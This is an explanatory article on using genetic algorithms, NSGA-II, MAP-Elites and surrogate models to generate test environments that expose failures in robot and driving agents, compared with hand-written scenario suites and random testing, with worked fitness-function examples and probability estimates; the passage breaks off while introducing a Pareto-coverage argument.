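# Evolutionary search for test environments that expose agent failures, compared with hand-written scenario suites

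## Agents, test environments and the two ways to obtain them

A software agent, such as the controller of a robot or a self-driving car, makes a long series of decisions in a world that changes in response. Developers usually test it by letting it act in a simulated world and recording whether it does its job without an accident. People can write these worlds by hand, using the agent's requirements, accident records or experience, or a program can generate them. Genetic algorithms, one family of such programs, create new test worlds from the ones in which the agent has done worst so far. US Navy researchers tried this on vehicle controllers in the early 1990s, and others have since applied it to driving systems, robots, trained policies and, recently, agents built on language models.

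Comparing the two approaches takes a handful of terms, and a cleaning robot in a room is enough to explain them.

### The parts of a test

The agent under test is the program that steers the robot. At each step it receives an observation, perhaps a camera image and the state of the robot's bumper, and picks an action, such as driving forward or turning left. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An engineer may have written the policy by hand, the agent may have learned it by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), or a language model may choose the actions from a text description of the room.

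Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, describe an agent acting in an environment as a Markov decision process ⟨S, A, R, P⟩. S is the set of states as the agent observes them, A is the set of actions, R is the reward for taking an action in a state, and P is the probability of each next state after an action. A policy π is a function from S to A. In the policies they review, a neural network assigns a probability to every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest probability.

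An environment configuration specifies where the walls, furniture, dirt and charger are in one room. A scenario adds the task and the events. For example, the robot must clean 95% of the floor and be back at its charger within forty minutes, and a cat walks in after ten minutes. The oracle is the rule used to grade the record of a run as a pass or a fail.

Writing an oracle takes careful thought. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) describes a small simulated car that searches for a target on a randomly generated road network. The simulation logs an accident when the car hits a parked car, hits a moving one, leaves the road, or crosses the centre line "without justification". The last rule requires testers to decide what justifies crossing, since a car has to cross the line to overtake. When nobody can state the right outcome in advance,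 testers can compare runs with each other, which is called metamorphic testing. Mazouni and colleagues give the example of an addition program, which should return the same sum for (a, b) as for (b, a), whatever that sum is. A tester could likewise mirror the room left to right and expect the robot to clean about as much of it.

### Why one room does not give one result

Suppose the robot sometimes chooses at random which way to turn at an obstacle. In the same room with an open staircase, it may turn left and finish the job on one run, then turn right and fall on the next. Each room configuration e therefore has a probability of failure, q(e), and any single run fails with that probability.

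If q(e) is 10%, a single run passes 90% of the time, and three runs in a row all pass about 73% of the time. A tester needs 29 passes without a failure to claim, at the usual 95% confidence, that q(e) is below 10%. The failure region is the set of all configurations in which the agent fails, so when the outcome varies between runs, defining the region requires a threshold. For example, it could include all rooms where the robot fails in more than 5% of runs.

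Randomness can come from the environment as well as the policy. An agent that always takes its most likely action will do the same thing on the same observation, but something in the environment, such as the cat, may not. Hawkins and Alexander's simulation has both kinds of randomness, because the car and the cars around it pick some of their turns at random. They control this with two seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. An "external" seed fixes the map, including the start and the target, and an "internal" seed fixes the random decisions during the run. A developer needs both seeds to replay a run exactly, because with only the external seed, the map is the same but the outcome may differ.

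*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) lists nondeterministic algorithms among the problems carmakers face when they try to fit full autonomy into the V model, the standard process that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. The V model relies on repeatable tests, which nondeterministic algorithms do not provide.

### Hand-written suites

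A hand-written suite is a fixed set of scenarios that people designed. For the cleaning robot, they include a room with a staircase to test the requirement that it must not fall down stairs. They add a room full of cables after robots are returned with cables wound round their brushes, and a mirrored wardrobe because an engineer distrusts the distance sensor.

Real suites are built in much the same way. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European consumers, publishes protocols for testing automatic emergency braking. In its classic car-to-car tests, the car approaches a dummy vehicle that is stationary, moving more slowly or braking. The protocol fixes the speeds so that every manufacturer faces the same test. The public leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, takes its traffic scenarios from a typology of pre-crash situations that the US road safety agency compiled from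 accident records. Companies also keep private suites. According to Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, a newsletter post on finding failures by reinforcement learning, many makers of autonomous systems run their controllers through pre-defined scenarios, some based on real-world data.

A developer writes each test in such a suite for a specific reason. When the robot fails in the staircase room, the developer knows which requirement it broke and can test next month's version in the same room.

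A hand-written suite can miss situations that nobody thought of. Hawkins and Alexander give the example of overtaking an over-wide vehicle. If no requirement mentions it, a suite derived from the requirements will not contain it, and the controller probably has no logic for it either. The people who write the tests may share the programmers' wrong assumptions, so the suite can miss the very situations the program handles incorrectly. Hawkins and Alexander cite the 1986 Knight–Leveson experiment, in which separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. They expect a generator to reduce this problem, because an analyst who lists the elements of a situation (terrain, weather, other vehicles) is somewhat removed from any particular test. The analyst will also make mistakes, but they are less likely to match the programmers' mistakes.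 This argument is plausible, but their experiment did not include a hand-written suite and so could not test it.

### Random testing as a baseline

The simplest generator picks configurations at random. In *Genetic Algorithms for Dynamic Test Data Generation*, Michael, McGraw and colleagues describe this practice for ordinary software, where inputs are generated at random in the hope that they exercise the features of interest. They think this is unlikely to work when the inputs must satisfy complex constraints. For the robot, a program would place furniture at random and discard any room in which two pieces overlap.

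Random testing is easy to set up, so it is the natural baseline. A search is useful only if it finds more failures than random testing does with the same simulation budget. How hard random testing is to beat depends on how rare the failures are. If a randomly drawn test fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and getting that below 5% takes about 3/p tests. That is about 300 rooms for a failure that occurs in one room in a hundred, and about three million for a failure that occurs in one in a million. Koopman and Wagner also use a factor of about three, relative to the crash rate, when they argue that self-driving fleets need more than road tests.

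Random testing is not fully neutral, because somebody has to choose the distribution. In Hawkins and Alexander's study, the random maps tended to be small, so the car reached its target quickly and had less occasion to overtake. Two of the faults they had planted could only show during overtaking. The share of runs that exposed those two faults was 16 percentage points lower with random testing than with their guided method. For the other five faults, the gap was 3 to 6 points.

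Beating random testing also does not show how a search would compare with a suite written by experts. Most studies of search make only the easier comparison, with random testing.

### Three meanings of coverage

People who claim that a test set "covers" more than another can mean quite different things.

Higher coverage may mean that a test suite exercises more of the requirements or situations on some list. Hawkins and Alexander built such a list from three distances on each map: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the last junction to the target. They divided each distance into six levels, giving 216 cells (6 × 6 × 6), and counted how many cells the tests filled. This kind of coverage is easy to compute because the list is finite and known. It also assumes that all maps in one cell expose the same faults, which is a strong assumption when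 only three distances define a cell.

They may mean the share of the failure region that the tests reach. This is closer to what a developer wants, but harder to measure because nobody knows the extent of the failure region beforehand. If furniture can stand anywhere, the region also contains infinitely many rooms. In practice, researchers therefore count separate clusters of failures, or plant known faults and count how many the tests reveal.

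Or they may mean the variety of behaviour the tests provoke. Ten rooms where the robot falls down the same stairs are less useful than three where it falls in one, jams under a sofa in another and runs out of battery in the third. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a method that aims for this kind of variety. It looks for scenarios at the transitions between performance modes, where the vehicle switches from one kind of outcome to another, to give the test engineer some insight into how the software makes decisions.

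Covering many more situations need not reveal many more faults, as Hawkins and Alexander found when they compared a guided method with plain random testing. The guided method drew 20,000 candidate maps at random, with no breeding, and simulated only those that landed in an empty cell. It filled about 80% of the 216 cells, against 36% for random testing in the same computing time. Yet both methods revealed all seven planted faults. The average map revealed 5.05 faults under the guided method and 4.50 under random testing, a difference the two researchers do not regard as practically significant. Across a further series of test sets, situation coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs exposed a fault (r² = 0.168).

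I would not read much into the tie, because the study planted 20 faults and kept the seven that were easy to trigger, which left random testing little room to do badly. The weak correlation is still a reason not to treat a filled grid as evidence that the faults have been found.

### What a test costs

The most visible drawback of a hand-written suite is the time people spend writing it. Michael and colleagues call finding test inputs by hand extremely time-consuming when the software is complex. Humeniuk (2022) points out in *A search based framework for automatic generation of testing environments* that maze generators and the virtual worlds of computer games do not always provide the complexity a test needs, and that engineers often have to design the scenarios manually. A generator also takes people's time, mostly at the start, because somebody has to write the simulator, the oracle and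 the rules that keep two parked cars from occupying the same spot.

Studies of search usually give each method the same amount of simulator time, and this choice of unit affects the comparison. When Hawkins and Alexander gave both of their methods equal computing time, random testing simulated 218 maps on average, while the guided method simulated about 170, mainly because its maps made the car drive further. If they had given each method the same number of maps instead, random testing would have had fewer chances to find failures. A hand-written suite of fifty scenarios needs very little simulator time, unless the agent behaves randomly and each scenario needs its 29 runs.

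Someone then has to examine the failures. In the simulated car study, about a third of the runs contained an accident even with no planted fault switched on, because the controller had its own faults. Such an accident would be logged under whichever planted fault was active, though an engineer would probably not have found that fault by studying the run. Automatic generation can produce failures much faster than people can explain them, so a count of failures per simulator hour leaves out people's time, which may be the scarcest resource.

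### Fault combinations and flight paths, 1993–1994

As early as 1993, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong used a genetic algorithm for this work. Their paper, *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, set out to automate the traditional testing of controllers for autonomous vehicles. They ran a controller in a vehicle simulator, subjected it to faults, and had the algorithm search for combinations of faults that produced noteworthy behaviour.

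Exposing failures with hand-written environments is hard because some failures occur only when faults are combined. A cleaning robot may cope with a slipping wheel or a dusty stair sensor alone, but fall down the stairs when it has both. Twenty possible faults, each present or absent, allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million.

Schultz and colleagues used the search to look for both a minimal set of faults that degrades the vehicle's performance and a maximal set that the controller tolerates without significant loss. The minimal set shows which faults together cause the problem, because removing any one of them makes it go away. The maximal set roughly indicates how much margin the controller has. A hand-written suite of fault tests would normally supply neither, because the people who write it decide in advance which combinations to try.

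In 1994 Davies, McMaster and Stark, three engineers at a US Navy air warfare centre, proposed applying the same idea to flight software. In *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*, they described running a genetic algorithm "in reverse" to produce the most difficult test cases for a system instead of the best solutions. Their test cases were flight paths for a hostile interceptor, which the algorithm would shape to exploit the weaknesses of a friendly fighter escort. They wrote that nobody had used genetic algorithms for testing before, although their reference list includes a 1992 paper by Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong on testing vehicle controllers.

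The first attempt scored each path by distance alone. Scores improved rapidly, but some of the paths ran below ground. Davies and colleagues then added realistic speed limits and a more detailed score. The algorithm learned to close in on the target but did not find the 60-degree cone from which an attack would be most lethal, at least not in the time their desktop Macintosh allowed. They recommended removing impossible test cases from the population before the algorithm could breed from them. They also wanted to log the population during the run, because a long run can lose a small local dip in performance that may matter as much to a tester as the worst case.

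## How an evolutionary search builds test environments

Schultz and colleagues evolved combinations of faults, and Davies and colleagues evolved flight paths. To evolve whole rooms, a tester needs to encode each room as a string that a program can cut, mix and alter, and to score how close the agent came to failing in it. Nguyen and colleagues did both in 2009 for a simulated cleaning agent, and Nguyen's doctoral thesis describes the same experiments.

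The agent works in a square area that contains waste, dustbins, charging stations and obstacles. It explores the area, carries waste to the closest bin, recharges its battery and steers round obstacles. If it can no longer move or has too little power, it should stop safely. Several of these goals are active at once, and the program has rules for which goal gives way when two conflict. One of the two faults the tests exposed was in those rules.

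### Writing a room as genes

Nguyen lays a separate grid over the room for each kind of object. A cell holds 1 if an object stands there and 0 if it is empty, and each grid forms one gene. The waste grid has 12 × 12 cells, the obstacle grid 8 × 8, and the grids for dustbins and charging stations 2 × 2 each. A room is then a string of 216 ones and zeros, with 2²¹⁶ (about 10⁶⁵) possible strings.

The encoding limits what the search can find. An obstacle can stand only in one of 64 cells, so the search cannot produce a failure that requires a chair to be half a cell further left. It also cannot produce a person walking across the floor, because the encoding has no gene for one. The tester also decides how many objects of each kind a room may have. Nguyen suggests keeping bins and charging stations as scarce as they are in reality while allowing much more waste and many more obstacles. That probably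 makes failures easier to provoke but the rooms less like the floor the agent will clean.

The encoding depends on the environment. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) test a policy that parks a car. They describe a car park by four parameters: the target spot's number, the car's starting position, the direction it faces at the start, and which spots other cars occupy. With so few parameters, a person can read a failing test quickly, which is harder with 216 digits.

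### The first population

The search starts from a population of test environments, such as rooms. A program can generate them at random, or testers can supply cases they have already written, so a hand-written suite can be a starting point for a search as well as an alternative to it. Nguyen used the second approach to test BibFinder, a program in which several agents manage bibliographies. The search evolved messages to the agents, starting from fifteen test cases derived from the agents' goals.

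Biagiola and Tonella offer another source of starting configurations for agents that learned by trial and error. Such an agent fails often during training, and the training log records the configurations in which it failed. The finished agent may well handle these after further training, but a small change can make it fail again. In their example, a parking agent once failed because another car stood next to the target spot. If the trained agent can handle that, it may still fail when its own car starts out facing away from the target.

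Starting the search from testers' cases already known to cause trouble saves time. But new rooms resemble their parents, so the population may stay close to what the testers had already thought of.

### Running and scoring a room

Nguyen derives the score from the requirements. In the thesis's example, the manager of an airport building wants a robust cleaner. Robustness here means keeping the battery charged and avoiding obstacles, and each of these is expressed as a number with a threshold, such as a battery level that must stay above 10%. The threshold serves as the oracle and the number as the fitness function. The search needs the number because, with only a pass or fail result, every passing room would have the same score and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing which ones to breed from.

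The 2009 experiments used only the distance to obstacles. The agent picks its next target at random while exploring, so in the same room it may graze an obstacle on one run and avoid them all on the next. The team therefore ran a pilot to find how many runs would give a stable score. The average score settled after a mean of 4.6 runs, so they chose five per room. Each run lasted 40 to 60 seconds, long enough for the agent to visit every cell several times.

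Five runs make the score less noisy, but they are too few to catch a rare failure reliably. If the agent hits something in 10% of runs in a given room, there is only a 41% chance that five runs will include a collision. If they include none, the search may discard the room as harmless.

Let D be the list of distances between the agent and its closest obstacle, recorded throughout all five runs, and let ε be the smallest distance that the tester allows. The search tries to make the following function as small as possible:

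- f = min(D) + w₁ · Q₁(D) + w₃ · Q₃(D), if min(D) > ε
- f = min(D) − ε, if min(D) ≤ ε
- f = +∞, if the agent cannot move and stops safely

A quarter of the recorded distances lie below the lower quartile, Q₁, and three quarters lie below the upper quartile, Q₃. The team set ε to 0.05 and both weights, w₁ and w₃, to 1/3.

For example, in an invented room with a few chairs set far apart, the robot's smallest distance to a chair is 0.08 and the quartiles are 0.15 and 0.30, so f = 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.23. In a second invented room, chairs line a corridor. The smallest distance is still 0.08, but the quartiles are 0.09 and 0.15, so f = 0.08 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.16. The corridor's lower score is better because the robot spends more of its time near chairs, and a small change to the room is more likely to cause a collision.

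If a mutation shifts one chair in the corridor and the robot comes within 0.02 of it, the distance is below the threshold, so the formula no longer includes the quartiles and f = 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03. A collision, at distance zero, gives −0.05, the best possible score. Rooms that break the threshold always score 0 or less. Because the two quartiles can never be smaller than the minimum, all other rooms score above 0.083, so every failing room ranks ahead of every passing one.

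The weights are harder to defend. Nguyen writes that they must be close to 0, since the quartiles matter less than the minimum and should separate rooms that have the same minimum. At 1/3, the quartiles can also outweigh a difference in the minimum. If the robot in the room with scattered chairs had come as close as 0.06, that room would score 0.21 and still lose to the corridor at 0.16, even though the robot would have come closer to failing in the room with chairs. This may be good, because a single near miss can be luck. According to the thesis, pilot experiments without the quartiles worked less well, but Nguyen does not compare different weights.

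The infinite score deals with a problem similar to the underground flight paths of 1994. If the search could place obstacles freely, it could wall the agent in. The distances would all be tiny and the score excellent, yet a robot that is boxed in and stops safely has met its requirements. Giving such a room the worst possible score keeps the algorithm from using it to produce new rooms. The rule covers only this trivial case. A room whose waste lies behind a gap narrower than twice the threshold would still pass as a good test, although any robot that went through the gap would come closer to an obstacle than the threshold allows.

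### Selection, crossover and mutation

Once the rooms have scores, the algorithm picks two of the best as parents. Crossover combines their genes into new rooms. One child might take its obstacles from the first parent and its waste from the second, or the upper half of its obstacle grid from one and the lower half from the other. Mutation then has some chance of changing a few digits, which makes an object appear, vanish or move. The new rooms join the population, the agent runs in them, and the cycle repeats.

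Crossover is useful when the parents are difficult for different reasons that can coexist, such as a narrow passage in one room and a remote charging station in another. It can also destroy what made a parent difficult, for example when the algorithm cuts the grid along the passage and each child inherits only one of its walls.

Biagiola and Tonella illustrate the operation with an example from the parking environment. The first parent has target spot 20, heading 0.0, parked cars in spots 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19, and starting position (0.0, 0.0). The second parent has target spot 15, heading 0.5 (half a turn), parked cars in spots 1, 3 and 9, and starting position (−1.0, 7.5). The program cuts both parameter lists at a random point, here after the first parameter, and swaps what follows. One child therefore has target spot 20 with the second parent's heading, parked cars and starting position,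 and the other has target spot 15 with the first parent's.

A child can break the rules of the environment even when both parents obey them. If a child inherited target spot 3 from one parent and a car parked in spot 3 from the other, no driver could pass the test. Nguyen's function gives a useless room a bad score after the agent has run in it, but Biagiola and Tonella check validity beforehand and accept a crossover only if both children are valid. For example, the target must be free, and the car's second coordinate must lie between −5 and 5. In their worked example that coordinate is 7.5, so the tool would reject the swap. Davies and colleagues had recommended a similar approach in 1994.

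In the general procedure that Nguyen describes, the search stops when scores have not improved for a set number of generations, but in the experiments the team fixed the number of generations in advance. They used a steady-state genetic algorithm, which adds one new room per generation rather than replacing the whole population, so 120 generations produce 120 new rooms. With the five runs of each room done in parallel, 120 generations take between 80 minutes and two hours.

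### What the search found in 2009

In the first experiment, the search arranged all the waste, obstacles, bins and charging stations. The agent was an early version that could not find shortest routes. The team ran the search for 60, 90 and 120 generations and, for comparison, tested the agent in 60, 90 and 120 random rooms, using the same encoding and fitness function. The budgets were equal, apart from any runs the search needed to score its starting population.

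Both methods exposed the same two faults. When its battery ran low, the agent put recharging ahead of avoiding obstacles and hit them on its way to the charging station. It also came too close to obstacles when it did not need to recharge. All three searches reached the optimal score of −0.05, which represents a collision, but none of the random test sets did.

Nguyen concludes that the search produced more challenging tests, which is true by the measure the search was optimising. For an engineer, the search and random testing are closer to equal, because a better score on a fault that both exposed may make the fault easier to notice but does not reveal a new one.

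In the second, harder experiment, the agent could now find the shortest route round obstacles. The team also made the recharging fault more difficult to trigger by letting recharging override obstacle avoidance only when the battery fell below 5%, instead of 20%. They placed two charging stations, two bins and six obstacles by hand. Three of the obstacles formed a trap in the top right corner, with one way in and out, where a robot busy collecting waste could drain its battery. Only the waste was left to be placed by the search or at random.

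In runs of 90, 120 and 200 generations, the search found both faults every time. Random testing, with 90, 120 and 200 rooms, found only the easier one, in which the robot comes too close to obstacles. The other fault occurs only when the battery is almost empty, and the fitness function contains no term for the battery. The search probably found this fault because the fitness function uses quartiles. Waste in the trap keeps the robot near obstacles for a long time, which improves the score and also drains the battery.

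This is the clearest advantage for search in the 2009 work, but it rests on three runs per method. If the method made no difference and three of the six runs found the recharging fault by luck, the chance that all three would be search runs is 1 in 20. The researchers also knew about the fault when they designed the room, and had made it harder to find after random testing found it once. This was reasonable, because they couldn't have distinguished the methods if both succeeded. But it means the experiment measured how well each method rediscovers a known fault in a room built to provoke it.

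Neither experiment included a hand-written suite. The room in the second experiment was partly hand-written, because people had devised and built the trap, and the search only had to find where to put the waste. A suite author who thought of the trap might well have filled it with waste too.

### Two scores at once

An agent can fail in several ways, each with its own score. Adding the scores together requires someone to decide how much battery drain counts as much as one near miss. The thesis left this problem for future work, and in 2012 Nguyen and colleagues addressed it with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps the scores separate. For example, the search might try to raise both the battery power that the robot uses and the number of obstacles it encounters.

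NSGA-II ranks rooms by dominance. One room dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here are four invented rooms:

| Invented room | Battery used | Obstacles encountered |
|---|---|---|
| Long hall | 90% | 2 |
| Furnished office | 75% | 4 |
| Storeroom | 60% | 7 |
| Waiting room | 55% | 5 |

The storeroom dominates the waiting room because it drains more power and contains more encounters. No room dominates the hall, the office or the storeroom, so these three form the Pareto front. Any room with more encounters than the hall drains less battery.

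In each generation, NSGA-II breeds as many new rooms as the population already holds and pools them with the old ones. It puts the rooms that no other room dominates into a first group, the undominated rooms among the rest into a second, and so on. It then fills the next population from these groups in order. If the last group does not fit, the algorithm keeps the rooms in it whose scores lie furthest from their neighbours' scores, which spreads the survivors along the front. At the end, the tester gets the whole front, from the room that drains the battery to the one full of obstacles, without having chosen any weights.

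Nguyen and colleagues evaluated their approach on two simulated agents and concluded that it finds good test cases automatically. Other researchers have built on the scheme. Humeniuk's framework, AmbieGen, also runs NSGA-II with two objectives, one of which measures how far the system's behaviour deviates. *Preference-Based Many-objective Evolutionary Testing Generates Harder Test Cases for Autonomous Agents* extends Nguyen and colleagues' two objectives to seven and reports harder test cases than theirs. With seven objectives, dominance alone ranks few pairs of rooms. If the scores of two random rooms are independent, neither room dominates the other in half of all pairs with two objectives and in about 98% with seven. A preference-based method has additional information for choosing between such rooms. Even with two objectives, searching for a Pareto front has limits as a way to map failures,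 which the theory makes precise.

### An archive of worst cases

A genetic algorithm that keeps breeding from its best rooms tends to produce many versions of one room. If a room with a trap in the top right corner scores −0.05, its descendants soon fill the population, and the tester gets dozens of tests of the same weakness. That would be fine for designing an antenna, where one good design is enough, but someone testing a robot needs rooms that expose different weaknesses.

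Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, an algorithm that builds variety into the population. They developed it for design problems such as finding fast robots of every height and weight. The user picks a few features and divides each into steps, which gives a grid. Each cell holds at most one solution, the best found so far whose feature values fall in that cell.

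Adapted to the cleaning robot, the grid might have eight levels for the number of obstacles and six for the amount of waste, 48 cells in all. The search would run as follows:

1. Generate some random rooms, run the agent in each, and put each room in its cell. If two rooms belong in the same cell, keep the one with the lower f.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a new room from its occupant by mutation, crossover or both.
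3. Run the agent in the new room, compute f, and count the obstacles and the waste to find the room's cell.
4. Put the new room there if the cell is empty or the occupant has a higher f. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Each room competes only with rooms of its own kind. If a new, sparsely furnished room scores 0.11 and the room already in its cell scores 0.16, the new room replaces it because its score is lower, even if a crowded room elsewhere in the grid has already produced a collision. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, descendants of the crowded room would soon displace the sparse one.

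An archive also differs from a Pareto front in this way. A front contains only rooms that no other room beats on all objectives. Mouret and Clune point out that optimisers of that type do not report the best solution in a region where no solution can be the overall best or lie on the front. For a tester, almost empty rooms could be such a region. The agent may fail less dramatically there than elsewhere, but the failure would be more worrying because those rooms should be easy.

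Evolving environments for all cells at once can also improve the results in each cell, because a mutation of a crowded room may produce a very good sparse one. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. They describe their own results as preliminary.

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used the algorithm, through a tool called DeepHyperion, to test neural networks that keep a car in its lane. Each test is a road, defined by a smooth curve connecting a short list of control points. A valid road must stay inside a 250 × 250 square, must not cross itself, and must end somewhere other than where it began. The grid's two features are the number of turns and the curvature of the road. Fitness is measured at the moment when the car is farthest from the middle of the lane. It is highest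 when the car stays in the middle, falls as the car nears the edge, and turns negative when the car leaves its lane.

Unlike the basic algorithm, DeepHyperion keeps the first road in each cell on which the car fails, even if the search later finds one that causes a worse failure. This suits testing because a developer learns little more from a car two metres off the road than from a car one metre off it.

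The team ran the tool several times for each simulator and merged the maps, so that a cell could hold several roads. They then computed the share of roads in each cell on which the car failed, which they call a failure probability. It is useful for comparing cells, but it is not the chance that the car fails on a randomly chosen road with three turns, because the search had already picked the worst roads it could find.

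According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty because no solution with its features exists or because the search did not find one. If the agent passes in a cell's room, it could still fail in another room with the same features, since the cell holds only the worst room found so far.

The archive resembles Hawkins and Alexander's grid of road maps, except that MAP-Elites breeds new environments from those already in the archive and keeps the worst case in each cell. Hawkins and Alexander found a weak link between filling cells and exposing faults, so testers should still choose features carefully. For example, grouping roads by number of turns separates roads that look different, but the car may fail on all of them for the same reason.

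The algorithm gains variety but searches more slowly, because it picks parents without regard to their scores and so does little to favour failures. According to *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023), this may make it slow to converge when the search space has many dimensions, and it works best when there are few. A room with 216 digits would probably be much harder to search than a road with nine control points, which has 18 coordinates.

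### A cheap predictor in place of the simulator

Most of the computing time in all these searches goes to running the simulator, much of it on environments where the agent does not fail. A surrogate model reduces this waste. It is a learned function that estimates how likely the agent is to fail in a given environment configuration, without running the agent. Each estimate takes a fraction of a second, so the genetic algorithm can run for many generations before using the simulator.

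Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, builds its surrogate from the log of the agent's own training. A reinforcement learning agent practises in many configurations, and the log records whether it failed in each one. Indago uses these records to train a neural network to predict failure from the configuration. Failures are common early in training but become rare as the agent improves, so the log may contain many more passes than failures. In that case, Indago gives each failure extra weight. If there are too few failures even for that, it instead trains the network to predict how close the agent came to failing.

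A genetic algorithm then searches for the configuration with the highest predicted probability of failure. It starts from random configurations or past failures, copies the best of each generation unchanged into the next, and fills the remaining places by crossover and mutation. It regularly replaces the worst members with new ones to keep the population from stagnating. When the time is up, the tool runs the agent in the configuration with the highest prediction, and the test exposes a failure only if the agent fails in that run.

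The surrogate can also guide mutation. A simulator's result doesn't show which parameter to change, but a neural network has a gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if each parameter changed slightly. Indago can use the gradient to find the parameter with the largest effect and change it in the direction that raises the predicted risk. If the gradient is largest for the car's heading and positive, Indago increases the heading. It can also pick a parameter at random, as an ordinary genetic algorithm does.

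Biagiola and Tonella discuss why the predictions can be wrong. The log may not be large or varied enough. The agent acts partly at random during training, in order to explore, so it may have failed in a configuration because of an unlucky move. Most of the failures also come from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Biagiola and Tonella argue that the predictions only need to guide the search in roughly the right direction. Their results give this some support, since Indago found about 50% more failures than an earlier sampling method, but they did not compare it with a hand-written suite.

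The surrogate does more harm when it wrongly predicts a pass than when it wrongly predicts a failure. A wrongly predicted failure wastes one simulator run, which reveals the error, but a configuration wrongly predicted to pass is never simulated, so the tester doesn't learn that the agent fails there. Failures unlike anything in the training log are the most likely to be missed this way, and they are also the ones that people writing a suite by hand would have the most trouble imagining.

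## What theory says the search can and cannot find

Random testing will eventually hit any failure that occurs in a fixed share of configurations, but it may take a long time. If the agent always does the same thing in the same room and fails in a share p of all rooms, about 3/p random tests give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The first failure takes 1/p tests on average, and running that many gives about a 63% chance of seeing one. For p = 1/1000, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 tests, and the average is 1,000. Researchers who compare random methods often report the average number of tests to the first failure as the F-measure, as *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) explains.

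Both figures depend only on p, however many variables a room has. Suppose a cleaning robot fails in one room in a thousand because of where the furniture stands. If the tester adds ten genes for wall colour, which doesn't affect the robot, the robot still fails in one room in a thousand and random testing takes as long as before. Testing every combination on a grid would take at least 2¹⁰ times as many tests as before. Extra variables slow random testing only if they make failures rarer. If the robot fails only when each of k settings falls in one particular tenth of its range, for example, then p = 10⁻ᵏ, and finding a failure takes an average of a thousand random tests for three such settings and a million for six.

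*The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (2012) relates finding every kind of failure to the coupon collector problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to get every type of object in a box. If one of a robot's faults shows in one room in 100, another in one in 1,000 and a third in one in 10,000, random testing needs about 10,100 rooms on average to expose all three, nearly all of them because of the rarest fault. Search can therefore improve most on random testing when failures are rare, provided that something guides it toward them.

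### Scores that lead to a failure and scores that do not

A genetic algorithm can use passing tests to guide its search, because the fitness function ranks them. *Learning How to Search* (2021) describes this for ordinary software, where a fitness function can measure how close an input came to the outcome the tester wants. If a program crashes only when x equals 4,711, the score |x − 4,711| ranks 4,700 above 12, although neither causes a crash.

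Suppose a room has 20 floor cells that can each hold a box or stay empty, and a robot gets stuck in exactly one of the 2²⁰ arrangements. Random testing would need about a million tests on average to find it. But if the robot's tightest clearance shrinks by a centimetre for every cell that matches the failing arrangement, a simple search could change one randomly chosen cell at a time and keep the change if the clearance shrinks. If it starts with ten cells wrong, the chance of picking a wrong one is 10 in 20, then 9 in 20 once one is corrected, and so on. The expected number of tests is 20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1, or about 59. A genetic algorithm would need more, perhaps a few hundred, because it tests a whole population.

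The advantage disappears if all the arrangements that don't cause the failure get the same score. Suppose the robot gets stuck because of a programming error that only one of the 2²⁰ arrangements triggers, and each is equally likely to be that one. Every untried arrangement then has the same chance of triggering the error, so the search has no basis for choosing among them. Even if it never repeated a test, it would need about half a million tests on average. A genetic algorithm may need more, since it often produces duplicates when it breeds from only a few parents.

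Testers can easily create a flat score by accident. According to Mazouni and colleagues, reward functions for tasks with a goal are often sparse, meaning the agent receives a positive reward at the goal and zero everywhere else. A tester who used such a reward as the fitness function would give the same score to every room where the robot finishes its job. Nguyen's team avoided this by recording the robot's distance to obstacles throughout each run.

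A misleading score is worse than a flat one. Suppose the robot slows down among boxes and fails only when at most four of the 20 cells hold a box, because it then drives too fast to stop at the stairs. About 0.6% of the arrangements meet this condition (6,196 of 1,048,576), so random testing finds one after about 170 rooms on average. A search that minimises the robot's distance to the nearest box starts with about ten boxes, keeps adding more because each one brings the robot closer to a box, and ends with a full floor. From there, a mutation would have to clear at least 16 cells at once to produce a failure.

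Nguyen's second experiment nearly had this problem, because its score measured only the distance to obstacles. If the robot had drained its battery on an open floor instead of in the trap, the score would have steered the search away from the battery fault. Testers can guard against this by running some random tests alongside the search. If the agent fails in rooms that score as harmless, the fitness function is missing a term.

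### Why Pareto optimisation crowds its tests together

Even a score that reliably leads to failures may lead to only a small part of the failure region. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, give a geometric argument for this. It applies to NSGA-II and other algorithms that look for a Pareto front, and it makes two assumptions:

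- The search optimises several numerical fitness functions at once, using Pareto optimality.
- The oracle decides from the fitness values whether a test fails, and the failures fill a region with as many dimensions as there are fitness functions.

With two fitness functions, the second assumption means that failures fill an area on a plot of one score against the other. In the automated valet parking system that Sorokin and colleagues tested, a test fails if the car comes too close to a pedestrian while driving too fast, so the failures fill a corner of the plot of distance against speed.

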